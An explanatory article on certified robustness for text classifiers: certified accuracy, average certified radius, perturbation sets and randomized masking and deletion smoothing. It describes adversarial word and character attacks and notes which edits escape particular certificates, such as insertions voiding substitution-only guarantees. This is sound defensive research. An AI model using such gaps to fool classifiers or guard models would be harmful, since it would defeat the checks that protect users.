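# Certified accuracy and average certified radius for language models: what they measure and when they can be compared across defences

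## What a robustness certificate for a text model states

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Neural networks do this well on average but still make unexpected mistakes. One network labelled the sentence "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides" positive, but switched to negative when "gives" replaced "provides", though few readers would see any difference between the two versions. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the label the classifier gives a particular text. Certified accuracy and the average certified radius summarise such proofs over a whole test set.

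### Why surviving an attack is weaker than a proof

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) report this example in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. HotFlip, a standard attack program, had missed it, and they found it only by running the network on every permitted variant of the sentence. HotFlip ranks words or characters by their importance to the output and greedily tries replacements. It can fail either because no harmful change exists or because the search missed one, and its result doesn't distinguish the two cases.

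Huang and colleagues measured how much such a search can miss, using typos in short film-review sentences, where up to three characters could each change to a neighbouring key on the keyboard. They trained one network on HotFlip's own output, a common defence. It classified 79.0% of the unaltered test sentences correctly, and 74.9% after HotFlip had attacked them. When they checked every permitted variant, only 25.8% of the sentences were classified correctly in all their variants, so HotFlip had missed a harmful variant for about half of the test sentences. With synonyms in place of typos the gap was small (76.8% against 74.6%), probably because there were far fewer variants to search, at most 5,136 per sentence for synonyms against more than 1.4 million for typos.

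A certificate for a longer text has to cover every variant without checking each one, because there are too many. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let every word of a film review change to one of a few similar words, which gave the median review $10^{31}$ variants.

The share of texts that a classifier gets right on every variant is at most its accuracy under attack and at least the share with a certificate. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof could raise the lower bound. Jia and colleagues report both bounds for 1,000 reviews. For a network that they trained with certification in mind, the upper bound was 75.0% and the lower bound 74.2%, which leaves little uncertainty about the true share. For the same architecture trained on randomly altered copies of the reviews, the bounds were 35.2% and 0.3%,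 and the true share could be anywhere between them.

### Perturbation set, certificate and radius

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier returns on a text $x$, and $d(x,x')$ for the number of changes that separate $x$ from another text $x'$. Somebody has to decide what counts as one change. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, count each insertion, deletion or substitution of a word, so that $d$ is an edit distance: the smallest number of such steps that turn one text into the other. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, count the positions at which two texts of equal length differ, which is the Hamming distance. Either way, the perturbation set of radius $r$ around $x$ is

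$$B_r(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') \le r\},$$

and a certificate is the guarantee that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_r(x).$$

The certified radius $R(x)$ is the largest $r$ for which the method can give this guarantee.

*CERT-ED* illustrates this with a spam email whose certified radius is 3. An attack program called Clare, run against an unprotected classifier, had inserted words into the email to produce a version at an edit distance of 2 from the original. This version lies inside the perturbation set, so we know without running the certified classifier that it will still label the email "spam".

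Some perturbation sets have no radius. In the film-review experiment above, every word may change at once, each within its own short list, so a certificate must cover the whole set. *SAFER* (2020) instead lets an attacker replace at most $R$ words, each with a synonym from a fixed table.

A certified radius is also a lower bound on the robust radius, which is the distance to the nearest input that changes the classifier's label. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for images. The robust radius is very hard to compute for a deep network, so the certified radius is used instead. If a text has a certified radius of 1, two changes may be enough to change its label, or the classifier may be robust to more changes than the method could prove.

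### The two summary figures

Take a test set of $n$ texts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is

$$\mathrm{CA}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } R(x_i)\ge r\big],$$

the share of all test texts that the classifier gets right and that have a certified radius of at least $r$. The average certified radius is

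$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

the mean certified radius over the test set, where a misclassified text counts as zero.

Suppose a test set has five reviews. The classifier gets four right, with certified radii 4, 2, 1 and 0. It gets the fifth wrong, and its wrong answer is stable under up to 5 changes. Certified accuracy is then 80% at radius 0, 60% at radius 1, 40% at radius 2, and 20% at radii 3 and 4. The average certified radius is $7/5 = 1.4$. The wrong answer contributes nothing to either figure, although it has the largest radius.

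Some papers leave misclassified inputs out of the average, which in this example would give $7/4 = 1.75$. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports both versions for an image classifier and shows how much the choice can matter. As the method's random noise increased, the mean radius over correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. Accuracy fell at the same time, so more images dropped out of that mean but counted as zeros in the other version. Below, "average certified radius" means the version with the zeros.

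Both measures come from image classification. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used certified accuracy to report results for smoothing, which later work applied to text. Zhai and colleagues added average certified radius because certified accuracy is a curve, with one value per radius, and two curves can cross. On a standard set of small photographs, their model had higher certified accuracy than an older one at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.5, but lower at 0.75 (43% against 47%). Average certified radius, which equals the area under the curve, was 0.556 for their model and 0.538 for the older one.

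The radius in that work is a continuous distance between images. A radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by 25 levels each. Such distances do not apply directly to text, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out, and a count of edits replaces them. The radius is then a whole number, and the area under the curve becomes the sum of the certified accuracies at radii 1, 2, 3 and so on (in the example, 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4). Certified accuracy can fall a lot from one radius to the next. For example, *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 38.80% at one character edit and 13.93% at two for a news classifier.

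### Guarantees that hold outright and guarantees that hold with high probability

The certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues hold with certainty because they follow from a deterministic bound on how much one edit can change the network's scores. A method of this kind may still fail to certify a text that is safe. Cohen and colleagues call such methods conservative, in contrast to exact methods, which always determine whether a harmful change exists.

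Randomized smoothing instead gives a probabilistic guarantee. It runs an ordinary classifier, the base model, on many randomly altered copies of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the base model's most common answer, and the certificate applies to this smoothed classifier. The radius depends on the vote share, the probability that the base model gives a given answer on a randomly altered copy. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates a cautious bound from a finite number of copies. An unlucky sample can make the bound too favourable, and the certified radius may then be too large. The chance of a wrong certificate is at most the failure probability $\alpha$, so the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

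That probability comes from the draw of copies and does not depend on the attacker. If the estimate is sound, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every text in the perturbation set, including the attacker's best choice.

The value of $\alpha$ varies between papers. Cohen and colleagues used 0.001, with 100,000 copies per image to estimate the vote share. Huang and colleagues' *CERT-ED* experiments used a confidence level of 95%, so $\alpha = 0.05$, with 4,000 copies per text. If each of 1,000 inputs gets its own certificate, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 1 when $\alpha = 0.001$ and at most 50 when $\alpha = 0.05$.

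### Constant, correct, and unchanged in meaning

A certificate proves that the output is constant. Whether the output is right is a separate matter. A classifier that returns "positive" on every text never changes its answer, so its true robust radius is unlimited on every review, the negative ones included. (Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, build an objection to the average on this case.)

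Certified accuracy and average certified radius both check the prediction against the test text's label, through the condition $f(x_i)=y_i$. A larger radius therefore need not raise certified accuracy. More noise in a smoothing method can widen the region in which the output is constant, but *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that the constant output must also be correct, and heavy noise makes correct outputs harder to get. *SAFER* calls a model "certified robust" on a text only if its predictions are correct on every allowed substitution, while Cohen and colleagues call a classifier "certifiably robust" if its prediction is provably constant. A sentence such as "the model is certifiably robust on 80% of texts" can therefore mean that the model's predictions for those texts are provably constant, or that they are also correct.

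The label $y_i$ belongs to the original text, and the certificate does not show that it also fits the edited variants. Treating a constant output as correct on all of them assumes that it does. This assumption quickly fails when edits can change arbitrary words. *CERT-ED* acknowledges in its limitations that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective. If a review calls a film "good", a certified radius of 1 guarantees that the classifier also returns "positive" for the version that calls it "terrible", which is a mistake. The problem is milder for a task like detecting fake news, where the label usually depends on features spread over the whole text.

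Even when the allowed changes are restricted to synonyms, they can alter a sentence's meaning. Wang and colleagues open with a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful", and warn that a language model may classify it differently if that word is replaced with "polite". It is not clear that the model would be wrong, since a polite response to a delay may not help anyone.

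Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, took word substitutions from four attack programs aimed at BERT, a widely used language model, and asked crowd workers to rate on a seven-point scale whether each one preserved the meaning. Even for TextFooler, the attack with the best ratings, only 24% of the substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree") when the workers saw the surrounding words. Because an attack usually changes several words and each change has to preserve the meaning, the researchers estimate that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks failed to do so. The estimate treats the words as independent, which they think, if anything, underestimates the share that fail. Attack programs tend to pick the less similar candidates, so a typical entry on a synonym list probably preserves meaning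 more often than these substitutions did. But a certificate covers every entry on the list, including the worst ones.

Tighter lists of substitutes help, such as those of Jia and colleagues, who allow at most eight neighbours per word and drop any that a language model scores as implausible in the sentence. They also require each substitute to be a neighbour of the original word, so substitutions cannot be chained. Their analysis of the vocabulary suggests why this matters. With chaining, 19,122 of 50,000 words would be connected in a single group that contains both "good" and "bad".

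Human judges must decide whether a given list is strict enough, and their answer depends on how the question is worded. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking them directly whether the change preserves the meaning of the passage. Earlier studies asked whether the two texts were similar, but two long reviews look similar even when the only difference is the word "not".

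## Choosing which changes to the text the radius counts

A radius of 2 means little unless we know which kind of change it counts. Most published certificates for text use one of five definitions of the perturbation set. We compare them using the four-word review "the film was good", looking at which altered versions each definition includes and what an attacker could do to get outside it.

### Synonyms from a fixed table

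Jia and colleagues give every position $i$ in a text $x$ a list $S(x,i)$ of permitted words, which always includes the original word. The perturbation set is

$$B(x)=\{x' : x'_i\in S(x,i)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

Suppose the input is "the film was good", where "film" may become "movie", "good" may become "great" or "fine", and the other two words have no substitutes. The set of allowed texts then has $2\times 3=6$ members, including "the movie was great" but not "the film was bad".

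The lists came from an existing attack program, which substituted words one at a time and judged each candidate in the text with all earlier substitutions made. Changing one word could therefore allow or rule out a change to another, so it is hard to say exactly which texts the attacker can reach. Jia and colleagues avoid both this problem and the chains described earlier by judging every substitute against the original text.

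*SAFER* adds a cap on the number of changed words. For a text of $L$ words, the set is

$$\{x' : d_H(x,x')\le R,\ x'_i\in S_{x_i}\ \text{for every } i\},$$

where $d_H$ is the Hamming distance and $S_w$ is the list for the word $w$. The list holds all words whose vectors (strings of numbers that represent how words are used) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that of $w$. In the experiments $R=L$, so there is no radius to average, just as with Jia and colleagues' set.

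*SAFER* also assumes that the synonym relation is symmetric. This matters because a deployed classifier receives the text after the attacker has altered it, and we want to know whether the original would have got the same label. If "great" is on the list for "good" but "good" is not on the list for "great", an attacker can change "the film was good" to "the film was great", and a certificate for the altered text will not cover the original. A similarity threshold gives a symmetric relation, but lists of nearest neighbours, like those of Jia and colleagues, may not.

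These guarantees apply only if the attacker cannot use words outside the table. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this assumption unrealistic, since a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. Some attack programs allow up to 50 synonyms per word, others generate substitutes with a language model as they run, and others misspell words. *SAFER* leaves such "out-of-list" attacks to future work.

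A defence of this kind may still help against changes outside its table, but nothing guarantees it. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the language model Alpaca with and without *SAFER*'s smoothing against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 52.0% to 57.0% on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, but lowered it from 58.5% to 55.5% on AG-News, a set of short news items to sort by topic.

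The choice of synonym table may also affect certified accuracy. *SAFER* reports 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method on the same collection of film reviews but with its own table, against 74.2% in the original work. Differences in training or in the sample of reviews may explain some of the gap, but a certified accuracy for synonyms is hard to interpret without knowing which table was used.

### Any word in place of another

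Zeng and colleagues drop the table. Their perturbation set contains every text of the same length that differs from the original in at most $d$ positions:

$$\{x' : d_H(x,x')\le d\}.$$

At $d=1$ this includes "the film was great", "the film was bad" and "the film was carburettor". It also includes "the film was g0od", because a misspelt word counts as one changed word, however many of its letters are wrong. The defender no longer has to guess which synonyms the attacker will use. The self-denoising study by Zhang and colleagues uses the same set for the same reason, and leaves *SAFER* out of its comparison of certified accuracy because the two guarantees cover different changes.

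Defences for this set usually hide words from the base model instead of replacing them at random. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that *SAFER*'s random replacement would be difficult to extend to the whole vocabulary, because it would typically destroy the meaning of the sentence.

A certificate that covers only substitutions assumes that the attacker cannot change the number of words. If an attacker inserts "so" before "the film was good", every word moves one place to the right, and all five positions differ even if we pad the original to the same length. Published attacks do insert words, and Huang and colleagues object in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word voids every such certificate.

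A classifier can stay accurate under attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues used Clare, an attack program that can insert words, against their own defence, whose guarantee covers insertions, and against Zeng and colleagues' defence, whose guarantee covers only substitutions. Zeng and colleagues' defence was more accurate on AG-News (77.3% against 67.9%). Huang and colleagues attribute this to speed. Their classifier runs faster, so within the ten-minute limit Clare could query it 8,891 times on average, against 4,253 times for the other. The comparison therefore doesn't show which classifier would be more accurate under an equal number of queries.

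### Insertions and deletions as well

*CERT-ED* lets the user choose which operations the attacker may perform. Write $o$ for the permitted subset of {delete, insert, substitute}, and $t$ for the rule that cuts a text into units. If $\mathrm{dist}_{o,t}(\bar{x},x)$ is the smallest number of permitted edits that turn $\bar{x}$ into $x$, the perturbation set is

$$B_r(x;o,t)=\{\bar{x} : \mathrm{dist}_{o,t}(\bar{x},x)\le r\}.$$

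With all three operations and $r=1$, the set around "the film was good" includes "the film was bad", "the film was not good" and "the film good".

The direction of the distance matters when the attacker has fewer kinds of edit available. Let $x$ be the text that the classifier receives and $\bar{x}$ a possible original. If the attacker can only insert words and the classifier receives "the film was not good", the set consists of versions with words removed, such as "the film was good", because the attacker could have produced the received text by inserting words into them.

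With *CERT-ED*'s method, ruling out insertions and deletions does not increase the certified radius, because the formula is the same whether the attacker may only substitute words or may also insert and delete them. Only ruling out substitutions can increase the radius.

This guarantee matters only if the attacker can't make more than $r$ edits. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since attackers may make many edits. In their main results, the median certified radius ranges from 2 to 8 words, depending on the dataset, so adding a whole sentence to a spam email will usually exceed the certified radius.

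### Character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues count single characters. Their set contains every string $x'$ with

$$d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(x,x')\le k,$$

where $d_{\mathrm{Lev}}$, the Levenshtein distance, is the edit distance counted in characters. At $k=1$ the set around our sentence includes "the film was god" and "the film was go od". Changes between upper and lower case cost nothing, because the classifier reads every capital as a lower-case letter.

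This definition is much wider than the neighbouring-key typos in the 2019 work on symbol substitutions. In that work, a single change gave at most 206 variants of an SST-2 sentence and 722 of an AG-News item. Allowing any single insertion, deletion or replacement raises these maxima to 33,742 and 85,686.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker edits at most $k$ characters. This is a strong assumption when $k$ is 1 or 2, since inserting "not" and a space takes four edits. A small $k$ also doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, because two edits turn "the film was good" into "the film was poor".

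### Reordering and changes to word vectors

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, define changes on the numbers that the classifier computes with. They pad or cut each text to $n$ words and represent it by two matrices. The matrix $w$ has one row for each word's vector, and the permutation matrix $u$ records the order of the words. The classifier receives the product $u\cdot w$. An attack replaces the pair $(u,w)$ with another pair $(u',w')$, and each operation has its own measure of size:

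- A synonym substitution leaves $u$ alone and exchanges rows of $w$. The radius adds up steps of similarity. In the authors' example, replacing "good" with "excellent" is one step and replacing it with "admirable" is four.
- A reordering leaves $w$ alone. If the word from position $r_i$ moves to position $i$, the size is $\sum_i |r_i-i|$. Turning our sentence into "was the film good" costs $2+1+1+0=4$.
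- An insertion overwrites the last rows of $w$ with the new words' vectors, and $u$ then moves these to their places. The size of the change to $w$ is a Euclidean distance between vectors.
- A deletion sets a word's vector to zero and moves it to the end. The size of the change to $w$ is the number of vectors set to zero.

The main change that edit distance adds to substitutions is reordering. If the input is "the film was good", a substitution certificate needs a radius of 3 to cover "was the film good", because three positions differ. An edit-distance certificate covers it at radius 2, because an attacker can delete "was" and insert it at the front.

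The attacker has to stay within the limit for the operation used, and these limits are hard to picture. Distances between vectors depend on the embedding, which assigns vectors to words, so inserting the same word can count as a larger or smaller change under a different embedding. *Text-CRS*'s threat model lets the attacker combine operations, but its theorems cover them one at a time. Huang and colleagues describe the certificates as covering limited changes of a single type. They calculate that, for texts of more than two words, the certificates don't guarantee robustness to even one edit in *CERT-ED*'s sense.

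### What counts as one change

The same altered text can have very different costs in different units. For "the film was good":

| Altered text | Word positions that differ | Word edits | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film was g0od | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the film was poor | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the film was great | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| the film was go od | not defined | 2 | 1 |
| the film was not good | not defined | 1 | 4 |
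| was the film good | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Inserting a space inside a word adds only one character, but it splits the word in two and so puts the text outside any set whose members all have the same number of words. Zeng and colleagues say that their defence also covers character-level attacks, but this is true only if each misspelling stays inside its word.

Most current language models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. How a tokenizer splits a word depends on its spelling, so it may keep "good" as one token but split "g0od" into two or three. An attacker who changes one character can therefore change several tokens, and may also change how many there are. If the certified radius were measured in the model's tokens, a radius of 1 might not cover one misspelt word.

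*CERT-ED* avoids this by separating the attacker's tokenizer, $t$ in the definition above, from the model's. In the experiments, $t$ splits the text at spaces, which matches how word-level attacks work, while the model keeps its own tokenizer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid the mismatch by certifying a network that reads one character at a time. They say tokenizers are an obstacle to extending their method to transformers, the architecture of current language models, because the extension would need a bound on how much a character edit can change the tokens.

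A radius can also be a share of the text. In the self-denoising study, a certificate at scale $d$ covers changes to at most $dL$ of the $L$ words, with $d$ between 1% and 10%. At 5%, the attacker may change one word of a 38-word news item or eleven words of a 231-word review. This unit suits errors that occur at a steady rate, such as transcription mistakes, better than it suits an attacker with a fixed number of edits, because 5% is a different number of words in texts of different lengths.

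Some definitions also restrict where changes can occur. In one task that Jia and colleagues study, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, and the attacker may alter only the second. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) divides the input into structural tokens, which it assumes nobody can alter, and a payload, and counts changed positions only in the payload. Its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the structural tokens, however large the radius.

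### When a constant answer is the wrong goal

As the earlier example of "good" and "terrible" showed, a certificate can cover texts that deserve different labels. We should therefore want a radius smaller than the number of changes needed to reach such a text. For our sentence, the largest radius we should want is 0 in words and at most 1 in characters, since "poor" is two character edits from "good".

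A synonym table keeps most reversals out of the set, at the price of assuming that the attacker respects the table. Sets that allow any word make no such assumption, but they include the reversals. How much this matters depends on the task, as *CERT-ED*'s results show for classifiers that all used a deletion rate of 90%:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Median certified radius (word edits) |
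|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 231 | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam emails) | 228 | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 93.18% | 5 |
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 91.72% | 3 |

The reviews and the spam emails are almost equally long, but the median radius is three times as large for the emails. The news items also have a larger median radius than the reviews, which are six times as long. At this deletion rate, a random copy of a news item keeps about four words on average, yet the majority vote over many copies is still correct for more than nine items in ten. These differences between datasets fit Huang and colleagues' point that a single word can decide a review's sentiment.

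The length of the text matters as well as the task. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained several character-level classifiers, and in one set-up accuracy on unaltered texts was almost equal, at about 70%, on AG-News, SST-2 and IMDB. When they tried every one-character edit, the share of texts still classified correctly in every version was 54.4% for AG-News, 45.2% for the single review sentences of SST-2 and 61.0% for the full reviews of IMDB. The most and least robust of the three were therefore both sentiment tasks. In another set-up, the SST-2 sentences that were still classified correctly after every edit averaged 109.5 characters, and the others averaged 93.2. They think one character is less likely to alter the meaning of a longer text.

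Comparisons between SST-2 and AG-News mix the effect of text length with the effect of how much the label depends on a few words. Zeng and colleagues could certify more than half of the texts against any change of five words on AG-News, but of only two words on SST-2. Wang and colleagues report average certified radii of 3.51 on AG-News and 1.58 on SST-2, and mention that SST-2 inputs are shorter and that their sentiment depends on a few emotional words. A low radius on short reviews may partly be correct behaviour, since many of these sentences change sentiment when one or two words change.

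Wang and colleagues also certify answers to GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, and report an average radius of 1.16. By their definition, a radius of 1 guarantees that the answer stays the same when any one word changes, including a number. But if an attacker changes "three apples" to "four apples" in a problem, the right answer usually changes too. A perfect solver would have a radius of 0 on such a problem, so a higher average on GSM8K is not obviously an improvement.

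A radius that counts arbitrary edits is better suited to spam and fake-news detection. These tasks depend less on single words, and people have a reason to attack the classifiers. Huang and colleagues chose three of their five datasets because attackers would have a motive, noting that few people have much to gain from fooling a classifier of film reviews or news topics.

### Certificates for paraphrase

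Ideally, we would certify that a classifier gives the same answer to every text with the same meaning. Counting edits is a poor substitute, because a paraphrase can be as many edits away as an unrelated sentence. For example, "I enjoyed the movie" and "shares fell on Monday" are both four word edits away from "the film was good".

Some recent methods are described as semantic but still certify a number of changed words or tokens. The *Provable Defense Framework* calls its measure a semantic distance, though it is the number of changed tokens in the payload. Wang and colleagues fill their random copies with synonyms, group the copies by meaning and keep only the largest group. These steps affect how the smoothed classifier votes, but the perturbation set is still every text within a certain number of changed words, counted after a language model has shortened the input to its most informative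 words.

Other work addresses paraphrase directly but has no worst-case guarantee. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) studies guard models, which score how safe a chatbot's response is, and defines perfect robustness as consistent scores for a response and its paraphrases. One language model writes the paraphrases, and a language model acting as judge removes those that change the meaning. The test covers only a finite list, so a paraphrase outside it may still get a different score.

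*Lumos* (2025) gives a statistical guarantee about how often a model responds acceptably to prompts drawn from a distribution the user specifies. It samples prompts from that distribution, counts the acceptable responses and uses a standard method to compute a confidence interval for the true success rate, say at the 95% level. If the rate is 99%, an attacker can still look for a prompt in the remaining 1%. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) has the model return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In its experiments on seven question-answering benchmarks, the sets remained fairly stable when the wording changed. However, the guarantee requires the test questions to be exchangeable with those used for calibration, which roughly means that both come from the same source in no particular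 order. An attacker who chooses the wording to cause an error can break this condition.

*NLP Verification* (2024) keeps the worst-case guarantee. It generates variants of a sentence that preserve its meaning, draws a region around their vectors and proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the region. The proof is about vectors, however, and the paper finds that a verified region can also contain the vectors of sentences with a different meaning, a mismatch it calls the embedding gap. A faithful paraphrase may also have a vector outside the region, where the proof does not apply.

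## Computing a radius by random masking or deletion

Once we have chosen a perturbation set, we can use randomized smoothing to compute how far the guarantee extends for each text. It works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. The versions for text descend from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), which hides most of an image's pixels at random. Zeng and colleagues hide words instead, and their guarantee covers substitutions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes random parts of the input, and its guarantee also covers insertions and deletions. *RS-Del* applied the method to malware detection, where the input is a program file and the units are bytes, and *CERT-ED* brought it to text.

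### From random copies to a vote share

Take a news item of 40 words and a masking rate of 90%. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make random copies of the item. Each copy keeps 4 of the 40 words, with every set of four positions equally likely, and shows a placeholder for the other 36.
2. Run the base model on a first batch of copies and note its most common answer, say "sports".
3. Run it on a second, larger batch of new copies and count the votes for "sports".
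4. Turn this count into a cautious lower bound on the vote share.
5. Find the largest number of changed words that cannot overturn the majority, whatever the new words are.

Zeng and colleagues use a first batch of 1,000 copies to choose the answer and a second batch of 5,000 to estimate its vote share. If they used a single batch for both, an answer that won by luck would also get an inflated vote share.

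The fourth step uses a standard method from statistics, the Clopper-Pearson bound. If $m$ of $n$ copies vote for the answer, the lower bound $\underline{p}$ is the vote share at which a count of $m$ or more would have probability exactly $\alpha$:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\underline{p})\ge m]=\alpha .$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of votes in $n$ independent copies when each votes for the answer with probability $p$. The bound lies above the true vote share with probability at most $\alpha$. If 4,536 of the 5,000 copies vote for "sports", the observed share is 90.7%, and the lower bound with $\alpha=0.05$ is 0.900.

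All the methods here train the base model on randomly altered copies of the training texts, because an ordinary classifier does badly on a text with nine in ten words missing. Zeng and colleagues start from BERT and the related model RoBERTa, which had already been trained to predict hidden words from the surrounding text.

### How many masked copies an attacker can touch

Let a text have $h$ words, of which each copy keeps $k$, and let an attacker change $d$ of them. Compare the copies of the original with those of the altered text, using the same $k$ positions for both. If none of the changed words is at a visible position, the two copies are identical and the base model must give the same answer to both. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ ways to choose the visible positions, and $\binom{h-d}{k}$ of them avoid all the changed words. The share of copies that the attacker can touch is therefore

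$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}} .$$

In the worst case, every touched copy had voted for the right answer and now votes for a wrong one. As Levine and Feizi prove, the vote share of any answer can then fall or rise by at most $\Delta$. The majority survives if

$$\underline{p}-\Delta > 0.5 .$$

For the news item, with $h=40$ and $k=4$, the values are:

| Changed words $d$ | Share of copies touched $\Delta$ | The lower bound must exceed |
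|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.777 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 0.493 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 0.552 | impossible |

A lower bound of 0.900 is enough for four words but not for five, so the certified radius is 4.

The proof uses only the base model's vote share, so it must assume that every copy showing an altered word changes its vote. In practice, many of these copies keep their vote. Zeng and colleagues try to exploit this by multiplying $\Delta$ by an estimated factor $\beta$ below 1, which weakens the condition but raises problems discussed in a later section.

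### The sampling budget and the failure probability

More copies bring the lower bound closer to the observed share. If we had used only 100 copies and 91 had voted for "sports", the bound would be 0.848, and the radius would drop from 4 to 3 even though the model is the same. A small sample limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. To certify six words, the bound must exceed 0.993, which takes at least 401 copies, all voting for the same label, at $\alpha=0.05$.

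The sampling budget also accounts for most of the computation. *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the bound, so certifying the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB takes 125 million runs of the base model. Each run takes less computation with deletion than with masking because the base model processes a shorter text, and the measured speed-up is about threefold.

Text papers commonly set $\alpha=0.05$. Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 texts per dataset, so this value allows an average of up to 50 wrong certificates per dataset. Levine and Feizi used the same value earlier for images.

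The actual number of wrong certificates is probably well below 50. A lower bound that is slightly too high matters only if it crosses one of the thresholds in the table above, which are far apart. Even then, an attacker succeeds only if the results on the touched copies are almost as bad as the worst case in the proof.

Still, there is little reason to accept 0.05, because a stricter value barely lowers the bound. In the example with 4,536 votes, $\alpha=0.001$ lowers it from 0.900 to 0.894. To have all 1,000 certificates correct at once with probability 95%, we could divide 0.05 by 1,000, which would lower the bound to 0.890 and leave the radius at 4. Levine and Feizi repeated their certification of two image collections with $\alpha=0.001$ and 100,000 copies in place of 0.05 and 10,000, and the median radii did not change.

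A stricter $\alpha$ matters more when few copies are sampled, or when a text's bound is just above a threshold. In the example, certifying a radius of six words would take 924 copies with unanimous predictions at $\alpha=0.001$, more than twice as many as at $\alpha=0.05$.

### Deletion and the longest common subsequence

Deletion smoothing removes each word from a copy of the input independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, the deletion rate, and closes the gaps. The masking proof compares copies position by position, which fails when an attacker can insert words. The proof in *RS-Del* instead compares the texts left after deletion.

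The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order. For "the film was good" and "the film was not good", it is "the film was good". Every copy of the longer text that has lost "not" could therefore also be a copy of the shorter one. At a deletion rate of 90%, for example, the shorter text produces the copy "film good" with probability $0.9^2\times0.1^2=0.0081$, because two words must be deleted and two must remain. The longer text must lose one more word, so its probability is $0.9$ times as large, or $0.00729$. This ratio is the same for every copy that the two texts share. The base model gives identical copies identical answers, so the votes on the shared copies split in the same way for both texts. Only the copies that still contain "not", 10% of those made from the longer text, can receive votes that we cannot predict.

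A substitution is worse for the defender because it leaves each text with a word that the other lacks. If "bad" replaces "good", the common subsequence shrinks to "the film was". After $r$ substitutions, a copy is shared only if random deletion removes all $r$ changed words, which happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. The attacker can therefore affect a share of $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, which replaces $\Delta$. *CERT-ED* proves that $r$ substitutions are the worst case among all mixtures of $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions, so a radius that is safe against them is safe against any mixture.

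Let $\mu_1$ be a lower bound on the vote share of the top answer and $\mu_2$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. In the worst case, the top answer loses every touched copy and the runner-up gains as many. The top answer stays ahead if

$$\mu_1-(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) > \mu_2+(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}),$$

and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius

$$r=\left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}}\frac{2+\mu_2-\mu_1}{2}\right\rfloor ,$$

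where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. With $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, $\mu_1=0.90$ and $\mu_2=0.10$, the fraction is 0.6 and its logarithm to base 0.9 is 4.85, so the radius is 4, as in the masking example.

This bound isn't the tightest possible. Smoothing proofs usually derive the bound from the worst base model that fits the observed vote share, but *RS-Del* found that calculation intractable for edit distance and uses a looser bound. The smoothed classifier may therefore be robust to more edits than the formula gives, even if its base model is the worst that fits the vote share.

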